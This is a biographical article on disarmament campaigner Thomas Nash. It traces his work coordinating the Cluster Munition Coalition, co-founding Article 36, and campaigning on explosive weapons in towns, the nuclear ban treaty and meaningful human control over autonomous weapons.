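# Thomas Nash: from cluster munitions campaigner to co-founder of Article 36

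## From the United Nations in Geneva to the ban on cluster munitions

Thomas Nash is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand. From 2004 until January 2011 he coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), the international alliance of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigned for a ban on cluster munitions. In 2011 he and Richard Moyes, an English colleague from that campaign, founded Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons control. He later returned to New Zealand and served on the Greater Wellington Regional Council from 2019 to 2025.

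A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens and scatters many smaller explosives, or submunitions, over a wide area. In or near a town, these hit civilians and soldiers alike. Some fail to explode and lie in fields, roads and houses, where they can kill people years later. Between October 2001 and March 2002, US forces dropped about 1,228 cluster bombs on Afghanistan, containing 248,056 submunitions. If just one in twenty failed to explode, more than 12,000 live submunitions remained on the ground.

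Those Afghan figures come from Human Rights Watch, as cited in *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), the main history of the ban. John Borrie wrote it for the UN's disarmament research institute with Norwegian funding. He was a New Zealand diplomat in Geneva when Nash started work there, and he spoke at several of the meetings he describes.

### Geneva, Ottawa and the consensus rule

Before 2007, governments had one forum for discussing cluster munitions, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework from 1980. Its members meet in Geneva and negotiate protocols restricting particular weapons. They decide by consensus, adopting a decision only if no state objects. One government can therefore prevent a negotiation from opening, and the prospect of its objection pushes the others towards wording it will accept.

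In November 2003 CCW members agreed a protocol on explosives left behind by war. It covered clearance, warnings and the sharing of information, but had no rules specific to cluster munitions or about their effects during an attack. China and Pakistan had objected to the cost of making submunitions more reliable, while Russia and the United States held that armies only needed to apply existing law better. Two years later China and Russia rejected a draft protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, which members had been negotiating since 2003. Diplomats who wanted rules on cluster munitions could expect similar opposition.

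Nash knew this forum from direct experience, though he had come to disarmament through the issue of nuclear weapons. In 1995, when he was 15, a maths teacher passed him a fax inviting secondary students to join a delegation to France, which was testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific. He raised the fare around his home town, Palmerston North, and went as the youngest member of the delegation, according to Massey University's *Disarmament campaigner in social entrepreneur role* (2018). He finished school in France and then took an honours degree in political science and French at Victoria University of Wellington.

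Late in 2000 New Zealand's disarmament mission in Geneva hired Nash, mainly for his French. He became executive assistant to the Disarmament Ambassador, Clive Pearson, and helped Pearson prepare for the 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms, as Scoop's *Cluster bomb campaign thanks Thomas Nash* (2011) records. The mission also sent him to meetings on the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which willing states had negotiated outside the CCW, and later put him on its CCW delegation. Borrie writes that Nash was struck by how people at the landmine meetings expected to get things done, while power politics dominated the CCW. In Victoria University of Wellington's profile of its former student, *How to get 400 organisations to campaign for disarmament*, Nash himself stresses the office work, saying that a grasp of political theory will not get a campaign running without budgets, project proposals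 and some idea of how to run a meeting.

Nash left Geneva in December 2002 and worked briefly in the Canadian foreign ministry's unit for the Mine Ban Treaty. In mid-2003 he began part-time consulting for Mines Action Canada, an NGO in Ottawa. By March 2004 the job was full-time and included the organisation's work on cluster munitions. Most accounts of this period mention only Mines Action Canada, but Borrie also mentions the ministry.

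### Building the coalition

The CMC, which Nash did not found, began with a meeting of NGOs on the margins of a conference at Dublin Castle in April 2003. They discussed why they kept raising concerns about cluster munitions in each new war and then dropping the subject. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, both leaders of the landmine campaign, feared that adding a second weapon would divert money and attention from that campaign. About ten organisations therefore agreed to set up a separate one. They launched the CMC in The Hague on 13 November 2003, with a name and a logo but no staff, and Hannon read out its first statement to the CCW.

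Nash became the contact point in the months after a campaign meeting in Copenhagen in March 2004. He was chosen because Mines Action Canada could pay for his time, while Landmine Action, a London NGO and the other strong candidate, had run out of campaign funds. In November 2004 the steering committee, the handful of NGOs that directed the coalition, made him interim coordinator. Some biographical notes call him "founding coordinator", which is fair in the sense that he was the first person to hold the post, but he did not start the coalition.

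Nash's task was to recruit NGOs and win over governments, and he thought the coalition's demand made this harder. The coalition called for no use, production or trade of cluster munitions until states had resolved the humanitarian problems. Several steering committee members liked this vague wording because hesitant governments could engage with it. Nash thought potential members and diplomats couldn't tell from it what the coalition wanted.

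He worked out an alternative with Moyes, who had joined Landmine Action in 2004 after working for a mine clearance charity in Cambodia and elsewhere. The two were compiling a survey of unexploded weapons, mostly by telephone and e-mail. Their evidence from Iraq and other wars suggested that submunitions failed far more often in combat than manufacturers claimed, so a ban on "unreliable" models would rest on test figures that only armies and manufacturers could check. They also argued, more radically, that even a submunition that always exploded would still be part of a weapon that covers a wide area, so better fuses could not make it lawful near civilians. And if campaigners accepted the reliability argument, governments could keep promising better bombs indefinitely while using the ones they had.

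In November 2004 Nash invited Rae McGrath, a veteran of the landmine campaign, to make this argument to CCW delegates, and chaired the session. McGrath called the forum "a diplomatic charade". A year later Landmine Action published a study by the academic Brian Rappert, edited by Moyes, which found that the British government had gathered no information of its own on what its cluster munitions did to civilians. Ministers had been assuring Parliament that they balanced military need against humanitarian harm, but Rappert's finding meant they had evidence only for the military need. Moyes and Nash saw the finding as a way to make users of the weapon prove their case.

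The steering committee moved more slowly. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to target the worst models first, and Goose advised against abandoning the CCW before its review conference in November 2006, which he wanted to treat as the forum's last chance. Borrie judges that advice tactically astute. Waiting let cautious governments see the CCW fail for themselves, which an NGO walkout in 2004 could not have done.

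The coalition's eventual size is uncertain. According to Massey University's profile, Nash led 300 NGOs, while Victoria University of Wellington gives a figure of 400 organisations in 100 countries. Neither gives a date for its count, and membership was growing, so both may be right for different years. Membership is also a poor measure of activity. One prominent campaigner told Borrie that the CMC had always been "top-heavy", better at talking to leaders than at organising people in the street.

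### Lebanon

Nash and Moyes had studied Lebanon before the war that made it the campaign's main example. In a 2005 report for Landmine Action, they reviewed the history of cluster munition use there and concluded that a prohibition developed outside the CCW would protect civilians best. No government had yet proposed such a prohibition.

In July and August 2006 Israel fought Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, for 34 days. Landmine Action published *Foreseeable Harm*, its study of the aftermath, that October. Rizvi (2006), in *Israel/Lebanon Conflict Leaves Deadly Legacy*, names Nash as co-author of the 52-page study. According to the study, Israeli forces fired 1,800 cluster rockets containing 1.2 million submunitions in the last 72 hours before the ceasefire. Nash estimated that up to a million had not exploded. The researchers counted three or four people killed or injured every day,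 and described farmers who could not harvest and crews who could not reach broken power lines or clear rubble. Justin Brady, a UN peacekeeping official, said the study matched what his colleagues were finding, though he was surer of "hundreds of thousands" of unexploded submunitions than of a million.

Later work supports the scale. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* estimates that Israel fired 4 million submunitions in the whole war, the vast majority in its final three days. That total includes more than the rockets, which explains much of the gap. The casualty rate in *Foreseeable Harm*, three a day, describes the first weeks, when families were returning to their villages, and did not last. Human Rights Watch counted close to 200 civilian casualties between the ceasefire and January 2008, a total that three a day would have produced in a little over two months.

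The war also changed the mood in Geneva. CCW delegates barely mentioned it when they met in late August. Then the CMC held a lunchtime briefing where Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance centre in southern Lebanon, showed slides of submunitions in homes, trees and village centres. Clark later called that briefing the start of the move out of the CCW. Participants still dispute how much the war mattered, and Norway's change of policy had begun before it.

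### From Oslo to Dublin

In October 2005 Norway's new coalition government committed itself to working for an international ban. Its lead official on the subject, Steffen Kongstad, had helped negotiate the Mine Ban Treaty and had learned from it that a breakaway negotiation needed a core group of committed governments and an NGO campaign strong enough to press the others. In March 2006 he attended a meeting organised by Landmine Action in London, partly to see whether he had either. He left thinking that the CMC needed strengthening but that the basic elements were there.

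The CCW review conference went as Goose had expected. Six states, among them Austria, Mexico and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. Britain countered with a text that offered only further discussion, which it had worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The conference adopted the British text. On the second-to-last day of the conference, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that he would invite governments to Oslo to start work on a ban. The negotiations that followed are known as the Oslo Process. Kongstad asked Mexican and New Zealand diplomats to help run them, and Austria, Ireland and Sweden joined this first version of the core group.

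The CMC had weeks to prepare. Its steering committee met at Kentwell Hall in Suffolk in January 2007 and appointed Goose and Simon Conway, the director of Landmine Action, as co-chairs. Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid became the third soon afterwards. Until then the committee had rotated its chairs, and Nash had often struggled to get decisions from it. Conway, whose London office housed the coalition, oversaw its practical operations. Goose had long experience of strategy, and the Norwegian government trusted Østern. The old quarrel over what to ban ended in a compromise, a call to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Hardly anyone at Kentwell liked the wording, but it appeared the next month in the declaration with which 46 governments in Oslo committed themselves to a treaty by the end of 2008.

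Survivors had been almost absent from the CCW. Many had multiple injuries and lived in poor countries far from Geneva, so travel was costly and hard. The day before the Oslo conference, the CMC and Norwegian People's Aid held a public forum. One speaker was Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian army deminer who had lost his hands and feet to a US-made submunition in 2000. Nash presented the forum's appeal for an urgent prohibition. Another member of the coalition, Handicap International, did most of the sustained work with survivors, and Borrie thanks its group of "Ban Advocates" for their leadership.

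Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Nash dealt with the core group on the CMC's behalf throughout, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator* (2011). The final negotiation opened in Dublin on 19 May 2008. Britain's support was in doubt at first, but it then announced that it would give up all its cluster munitions, after which other NATO members also joined. Human Rights Watch, Goose's organisation, takes credit in *111 nations agree landmark ban cluster bombs* (2008) for coordinating the negotiating effort and countering US pressure on allied governments. In Scoop's *Social Entrepreneur-in-residence* (2018), Nash recalls about 300 campaigners in Dublin, many of them survivors, and a room that "erupted with joy, relief, exhaustion" when the Irish foreign minister brought down the gavel. On 30 May, 107 states adopted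 the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It also requires its parties to clear contaminated land and assist victims, including families and affected communities. A self-destruct device alone does not exempt a weapon. To be exempt on technical grounds, a munition with light submunitions must contain fewer than ten, and each must weigh more than 4 kilograms, find and attack a single target, and be able both to destroy and to deactivate itself electronically. The position Nash and Moyes had taken in 2004 largely prevailed on this point. They compromised on Article 21, which lets parties fight alongside allies who still use cluster munitions.

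The convention entered into force on 1 August 2010, and its parties first met in Vientiane, Laos, that November. Nash then announced his departure and left on 31 January 2011. Goose called his skills and judgement "absolutely essential" to the coalition's success. This was a colleague's farewell tribute, but Borrie's more critical history also places Nash near the centre of the campaign from 2004 onwards.

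### Can a ban work without the great powers?

In 2010, Nash and the political scientist Matthew Bolton published their explanation of the outcome in "The Role of Middle Power–NGO Coalitions in Global Policy". Middle powers are states such as Norway or New Zealand that have enough money and standing to convene a negotiation but not enough power to dictate its result. Bolton and Nash argue that such states can change global policy in partnership with NGOs, even when the great powers resist.

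Much of what Borrie describes fits the model. NGOs had been bringing evidence to the CCW since 2000 but made no progress until a government offered another forum, and Norway needed outside pressure on the governments it was inviting. But Nash was explaining his own success, and the model does not account for how much depended on circumstance. The campaign benefited from an election in Norway and from a 2006 Belgian law that banned the weapon nationally and surprised almost everyone in the CCW. It also needed some fairly large powers, because without Britain, France and Germany the convention would have bound far fewer of the armies that owned the weapon. Seven of the 14 countries that had used cluster munitions adopted the text in Dublin, as did 17 of the 34 that had produced them.

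The biggest producers and users of cluster munitions, among them the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan, did not join the ban. Nash defended the treaty despite their absence in *Interview with Thomas Nash*, which the Catalan peace institute ICIP edited from a debate in Barcelona. He said campaigners often have to choose between "a good treaty with some countries missing" and a weak one that everybody signs. He also expected the stigma created by a good treaty to influence countries that hadn't joined. The United States had never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet he saw no evidence that it still produced or exported landmines. He predicted that cluster munitions would have no market in future.

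In November 2011 the CCW's members considered a protocol that would have prohibited older cluster munitions but permitted many newer ones. They failed to agree on it, so the consensus rule for once helped supporters of the ban. In *We are all Costa Ricans today*, Nash (2011) welcomed the outcome as a case of small and medium states refusing what the "big boys" wanted.

His forecast about stigma has held for the states that joined the convention but has done badly elsewhere. There has been no confirmed use of the weapon by any party since the convention was adopted. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) adds that 42 parties have destroyed their declared stockpiles, which held 179 million submunitions. Outside the treaty, the CMC's researchers found evidence of new production in nine countries over the past year. Israel announced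 in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but the country has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

The convention now has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed without ratifying. Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Lithuania left in March 2025, the first state to do so. Its government argued that Russia had used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine and would not hesitate to use them against NATO, and that among NATO's members on the Russian border only Lithuania and Norway had renounced them. Lithuania's withdrawal is more awkward for Bolton and Nash than the American absence, because Lithuania was one of the 25 states that called for prohibitions at the CCW in November 2006 and so belonged to the kind of coalition they describe.

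Russia and Ukraine both use cluster munitions in their war, and neither is a party to the treaty banning them. The CMC recorded 1,063 casualties worldwide in 2025, one of its highest annual totals, and at least 927 of them were in Ukraine. The United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send Ukraine more cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). In the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iran repeatedly fired missiles with cluster warheads at Israeli cities. Israel, the United States or both were also alleged to have used cluster munitions in Iran, but the CMC's researchers could not verify this, according to one of them in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

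The parties returned to Vientiane in September 2026 for their third review conference. They condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to the head of Cambodia's mine clearance agency in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). The convention's new five-year action plan goes further than earlier ones on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). Neither step binds Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar or Thailand, the five governments that the CMC's researchers named as users in the preceding year.

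## Article 36: its founding, its methods and its work on bombing and nuclear weapons

Nash and Moyes founded Article 36 in Oslo on 21 January 2011, ten days before Nash left the CMC. In a 2014 interview with UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, Nash said they wanted to move on to other weapons but could find no organisation that would leave them free to work on whichever weapon needed attention. The existing campaigns, including the two on landmines and cluster munitions, mostly dealt with one kind of weapon each.

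Article 36 began with only volunteers, according to its founding statement, and planned to keep files on current and future weapons, speak out about them and work with existing coalitions. It later became a British non-profit company. It lists the governments of Norway, Austria, Ireland, Switzerland and Britain among its past funders, and also acknowledges support from NGOs such as Norwegian People's Aid. Article 36 describes its work as independent of its funders, but Norway, Austria and Ireland had much the same aims and hosted or led some of the diplomacy it was promoting.

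Article 36's leading staff came from the cluster munitions campaign. Nash was director. Moyes, who had been policy director of Landmine Action and a co-chair of the CMC, led on policy. Laura Boillot had been the CMC's campaign manager and then its director. She is now a director of Article 36 alongside Moyes and coordinates its work on bombing. Landmine Action, by then renamed Action on Armed Violence, remained a close partner. In 2011 it published *Global Coalitions*, Moyes and Nash's introduction to working in international partnerships of NGOs. Its researchers also produced the casualty counts that Article 36's first big campaign relied on.

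Article 36's *Working in global coalitions* is a resource for people who belong to a coalition or are thinking of starting one. In the UNA-UK interview, Nash said that coalitions take hard work and patience, and that they need a mix of organisations, cultures and languages to achieve more than their members could separately.

Nash and Moyes used much the same method on each subject. They named a pattern of harm that diplomats had not been treating as one problem, and wrote short papers on what governments could do about it. Then they gathered NGOs around a common demand and looked for governments willing to act. A small office could do the first two steps alone, but the rest depended on those NGOs and governments, so it is hard to say how much Article 36 contributed to any result.

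### Who checks new weapons?

The organisation takes its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war. Under the article, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state designs its own review. No international body checks the result, and the state need not publish it.

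Nash helped to write *The roles of civil society in the development of standards* (Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, 2012), the fullest statement of what he and his colleagues thought was wrong with this system. They found that, 35 years after governments agreed the rule, only seven states had formal review processes whose details were public. These were Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, which is not a party to the protocol. Three more states probably had formal processes, and another thirteen had indicated that they had some kind of process but had released too little information to confirm it.

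The reviews that do take place are often narrow. Many officials mainly check whether a new weapon belongs to a category that is already illegal. They tend to consider its intended use rather than what soldiers may do with it, and some leave the decision to military lawyers without asking doctors or other outside experts. Most states do not review a weapon again once it has been used in battle. Rappert and colleagues knew of few if any cases in which a state had reopened a review after evidence of harm.

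Part of the difficulty affects every technology. The article draws on David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that controls are easy to introduce early, before anyone can show damage. By the time the damage is clear, money, careers and habits depend on the technology. This happened with cluster munitions, as campaigners had persuasive data only after armies had used them widely.

Rappert and colleagues argue that NGOs have been doing informally what states ought to do themselves. NGOs gather and analyse information, frame the problem, sometimes redefine the terms of the debate, and speak for the people affected. Rappert and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of this work. Data cannot settle whether an injury is acceptable, and analysis has the most influence when it addresses a decision that negotiators are already facing. In 2007, for example, Norwegian People's Aid tested the claim that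 self-destruct devices made submunitions safe while governments were deciding whether to exempt models that had them. NGOs also often have no clear mandate from the victims they speak for, and public interest in futuristic weapons can draw money away from work on weapons that are already killing people.

The article's most ambitious proposal is to treat weapons more like medicines, with tests before use, monitoring afterwards and published evidence. Nash returned to this comparison in a September 2015 interview with SciDev.Net, a science news site. According to Article 36, he complained that there was "virtually no public scrutiny" of how states develop and field new weapons, whereas new drugs and most consumer goods have to meet published standards. He added that landmines and cluster munitions might never have reached the market if states that took humanitarian concerns seriously had reviewed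 them.

The complaint about secrecy is well supported, but the claim about landmines and cluster munitions is doubtful, because armies used both widely before 1977 and the rule covers only new weapons. The United States reviews its weapons and has still kept its cluster munitions. The strictness of a review depends on the government conducting it, and Nash's condition about states that take humanitarian concerns seriously leaves out most of the problem.

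Better reviews would also have done little about the bombs, shells and nuclear weapons that took up much of Nash's time at Article 36. These weapons were already in service, and Britain had entered a reservation stating that the protocol's new rules do not regulate nuclear weapons.

### Bombing in towns and cities

On 29 March 2011, eight NGOs meeting in Geneva set up the International Network on Explosive Weapons. They were Oxfam, Save the Children, Human Rights Watch, Medact, Handicap International, IKV Pax Christi, Action on Armed Violence and Norwegian People's Aid. Article 36, then two months old, was not one of the eight, but Nash and Moyes became the network's coordinators.

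Moyes and Nash set out the reasoning that summer in *A New Agenda on Explosive Force* (2011). Public argument about recent wars had concentrated on a few notorious weapons, such as cluster munitions, incendiaries and uranium shells, and sometimes on whether anyone had used them, while ordinary high explosives did most of the harm to civilians. Moyes and Nash wanted to close this "moral outrage gap" by treating mortars, rockets, artillery shells, aircraft bombs and car bombs as a single category. All of them kill by blast and fragments over an area, and in a town that area contains people, homes, pipes and power lines. By US military estimates, someone 250 metres from the impact of a 500-pound bomb has a one in ten chance of being incapacitated.

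Their figures came from Action on Armed Violence, which recorded 18,360 people killed or injured by explosive weapons between October 2010 and May 2011. Of these, 13,875 were civilians, and 87% of the civilian casualties occurred in populated areas. The researchers counted only incidents reported in English-language media, so the true totals were probably higher.

The article also compares war with policing. Most people accept that police may sometimes shoot, but hardly anyone would accept police using artillery, because it would endanger the public they are there to protect. Moyes and Nash wanted some of that instinct to apply in war.

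No army was going to give up artillery, so rather than seek a ban, the campaigners asked where and when its use should be unacceptable. This made it easier for governments to take part but harder to define success. By 2015 Nash was calling for a political commitment to stop the use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas. More than 40 states, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross had recognised the problem by then.

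Governments agreed a political declaration in 2022. Boillot led the network through the negotiations, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade, an association of experts in the field. Article 36's *What we do* credits the organisation with turning bombing in populated areas into a distinct policy issue and, with its partners, driving the NGO side of the process. Nash coordinated the network from its start and was still its joint coordinator in December 2014, but he left Article 36 well before governments settled the text.

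More than 80 states have endorsed the declaration, launched in Dublin in November 2022. It commits them to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas, "as appropriate", when they expect harm to civilians. It isn't legally binding, and "as appropriate" leaves a good deal to each army's judgement. But the United States, Britain and France all endorsed it, even though the United States has never joined the cluster munitions ban. Nash had defended a strong treaty on cluster munitions despite the gaps in its membership, whereas the network accepted a weaker text for this declaration, and Russia, China and Israel still haven't endorsed it.

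### The case against consensus

Nash's experience of the CCW had made him impatient with consensus, and at Article 36 he turned this into a general argument. In *Restarting disarmament*, published by openDemocracy in May 2012, he and Moyes argued that when every state holds a veto, governments that prefer the status quo decide what everyone else may discuss. They also argued that continuing to hold consensus-based meetings does harm, because the meetings fill diplomats' calendars and leave little time for talks that might produce results. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body in Geneva, had by then failed for some fifteen years to start substantive work.

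Later that year Article 36 endorsed a joint NGO statement drafted by Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. Its best argument is that a state can already protect its sovereignty by declining to join a treaty. Defenders of consensus say it protects a state's right to decide for itself, but the veto it gives each state also stops other states from making a treaty. The statement also cited the July 2012 arms trade treaty negotiations, where delegates had weakened the text to satisfy a small minority that still refused to accept it.

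Nash told UNA-UK that consensus is always good to have, but that there should always be the option of a vote when talks are deadlocked or a handful of states are diluting the result until it means little. When a few states blocked the arms trade treaty again in 2013, for example, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

The main counterargument is that a majority that writes a disarmament treaty cannot make the minority disarm, and the minority often owns the weapons. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office, still treats the question as open and asks governments to balance progress against the legitimacy that comes from everyone's agreement. Nash had also benefited from the consensus rule. Under majority voting, supporters of the CCW's weaker 2011 protocol on cluster munitions could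 have tried to force it through.

### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons were the hardest test of this thinking. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges its parties to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but sets no deadline. From 2010, a growing number of governments discussed what a nuclear detonation would do to people. Sixteen issued a joint statement on this in 2012, and 125 supported a similar one in 2013. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on it in 2013 and 2014. Britain, France and the United States at first called such initiatives distractions, and a Russian diplomat described their supporters as "radical dreamers".

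The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) was already calling for a treaty to prohibit the weapons. In their openDemocracy article, Moyes and Nash urged states without nuclear weapons to lead the negotiations. They developed the idea with Acheson in *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), which Article 36 published with Reaching Critical Will.

They proposed a short treaty whose parties could not develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer, deploy, use or finance nuclear weapons, or help anyone else to do so. It would also cover the rights of victims and the clean-up of contaminated land. The detailed rules for dismantling arsenals could wait until a nuclear-armed state wanted to join. The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had likewise left some issues to a preparatory commission. Leaving out the technical rules would let willing states finish quickly and give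 the others fewer details to use as excuses for staying away.

The paper rejects three other routes. A ban on use alone would give most countries nothing to do, and might suggest that keeping the weapons was acceptable. A full nuclear weapons convention, with a timetable for elimination, would need the nuclear-armed states to lead, and they had shown no interest in doing so. The third route, which those states preferred, was to continue "step by step", but governments had first proposed many of the steps in the 1950s, and failure to agree on one step had become a reason not to attempt the next.

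Acheson, Moyes and Nash answered the objection that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would disarm nobody by arguing that treating those states as essential gives them control over whether talks start, how far they go and whether they succeed. They also expected the treaty to influence countries that stayed out through those that joined. A country that joined could no longer host an ally's nuclear weapons or help plan their use, and its banks and public funds would have to stop investing in the companies that make them. They added that the nuclear-armed states would hardly resist a treaty they expected to have no effect. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a government may also oppose a treaty that it thinks would harm something else.

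Nash (2014) answered the critics under his own name in *It's time for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons*, during the Vienna conference that December. He presented the ban as one building block among several, compatible with the NPT and with continued pressure on the nuclear-armed states. He saw no sense in waiting for the right conditions, because the treaty would help to create them. He predicted that Britain's debate on renewing its Trident nuclear submarines would be significantly different if negotiations on a ban were under way. The prediction was never tested, because Parliament voted for renewal in July 2016, eight months before the negotiations opened.

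He also wrote that the new norm would "certainly not make elimination less likely". Opponents disagreed, and the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* records their fear that states would choose whichever treaty suited them, weakening the NPT's system of inspections. All the ban's parties remain in the NPT, which suggests that this hasn't happened so far. In a 2017 commentary for the European Leadership Network, Tarja Cronberg argued that governments should work towards a verifiable prohibition instead. Her criticism concerns a central part of the 2014 design, which left much of the verification for later so that willing states could move quickly.

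The negotiations took the form Nash had wanted. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to hold them, and they ran in New York from March to July 2017. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members stayed away, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the text and one, the Netherlands, voted against. The Netherlands could have blocked it alone if the negotiations had required consensus. The treaty includes the duties concerning victims and the environment that the 2014 paper had suggested, but it does not mention financing.

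The treaty entered into force in 2021. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries had joined or were joining by December 2026. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, nor are the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. The last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties have just held their first review conference, where they agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. No state has given up a nuclear weapon under the treaty, so by its own standard the objection holds so far. Nash had argued that the treaty would work more slowly, through stigma, money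 and alliances, and nine years may be too short to judge that.

### How much credit is due to Nash?

Nash told Victoria University of Wellington that he was proud of developing "the strategy that directly resulted in" the nuclear treaty. Good evidence supports part of this claim. By May 2012, nearly five years before the talks began, he and Moyes were arguing in print that states without nuclear weapons should lead. The 2014 paper anticipated much of the treaty's final text. Nash also sat on ICAN's steering group, and Article 36 says that from 2013 it organised discussions where diplomats worked out their strategy.

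Much of the evidence for Article 36's influence comes from Article 36 itself. *Time for Europe to re-evaluate the nuclear ban treaty*, by Leo Hoffmann-Axthelm, who represented ICAN in Brussels, instead credits the initiative to Austria, Ireland and ICAN as a whole. In his own essay of December 2014, Nash gives great weight to the Norwegian and Mexican conferences. The 2014 paper quotes two other advocates of the idea, the Norwegian experts Gro Nystuen and Stein-Ivar Lothe Eide, who had written the year before that states without nuclear weapons would have to act themselves. Within Article 36, the staff page credits Moyes with a key role in developing the treaty.

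Nash helped to develop and spread an argument that made the negotiation seem possible, but governments then had to take the diplomatic risk of holding it, so "directly resulted" is too strong. The 2017 Nobel Peace Prize went to ICAN, which had 360 partner organisations in 90 countries by late 2014. Nash contributed to its work but is not a Nobel laureate.

Nash may have left Article 36 before the treaty was adopted. He was still speaking for the organisation in September 2015. An undated biography on the website of ICRAC, a committee of experts concerned with military robots, calls him Article 36's former director and says he is campaigning for New Zealand's Green Party. That fits his candidacy for Parliament in the September 2017 general election, so he probably left between those dates, most likely because he was returning to New Zealand.

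## Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Article 36 had a chance to call for rules on autonomous weapons before the technology spread. When it began working on explosive and nuclear weapons, armies had already used the former for decades, and a few states had held the latter for as long. Nash worked on autonomous weapons at Article 36 from 2012 and returned to the subject in New Zealand in 2018.

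An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted almost the same wording in 2012, and the peace research institute SIPRI still gives a similar one as the common definition. People design such a weapon, set its limits and decide to send it out, but nobody chooses the particular person or object it hits.

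An armed drone is not autonomous if a pilot flies it by remote control and picks its target. As Schmitt and Thurnher explain in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a "fire and forget" missile is not autonomous either, because although it flies by itself, the pilot has picked its target. Defensive guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx are harder to classify. The Phalanx detects incoming missiles by features such as speed and altitude and can fire at them automatically. In 2013 Nash considered these guns not quite autonomous, because they could not choose between different kinds of target. Article 36 now counts them as autonomous weapons but does not want to ban them.

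### The call for a ban

In March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on military systems that can select and attack targets autonomously. It claims in *Killer robots debate gets serious* to have been the first NGO to do so. That is debatable, because scientists and scholars had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to push for a similar prohibition, and the later campaign listed that committee among its member NGOs.

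Representatives of seven NGOs, including Article 36, met in New York on 19 October 2012 and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Many of them had worked together against landmines and cluster munitions. Article 36 hosted the public launch in London on 23 April 2013. The campaigners argued that machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that it would be unclear who was to blame for an unlawful killing. They also feared an arms race, and thought governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

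Nash sat on the leadership body of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, where Article 36 was one of nine member organisations. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, also a New Zealander, was the campaign's first coordinator. The campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) listed Nash as one of five principal spokespersons and as someone who could discuss British policy with journalists. A magazine that interviewed him that September described him, less precisely, as one of the campaign's coordinators.

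### What "human control" has to mean

On the day of the launch, Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a paper on British government policy. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords a month earlier that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. But the ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without a supervisor's approval. This would be "entirely legal", it said, provided the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles and followed the rules of engagement.

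The ministry did expect machines to have trouble with two of those principles. Distinction requires attackers to separate military targets from civilians, and proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ministry thought that artificial intelligence capable of applying both might arrive in less than 15 years. Article 36 objected to the idea that software could apply them at all. No formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so a commander has to make a moral judgement.

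Ministers could also keep their promise in a very thin sense. Somebody always sets the limits of a weapon's mission, so a government could call that human control and leave every later choice to the machine. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control, and listed three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners must know enough about the target area, the reason the system has suggested a target, the aim of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the attack.
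- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

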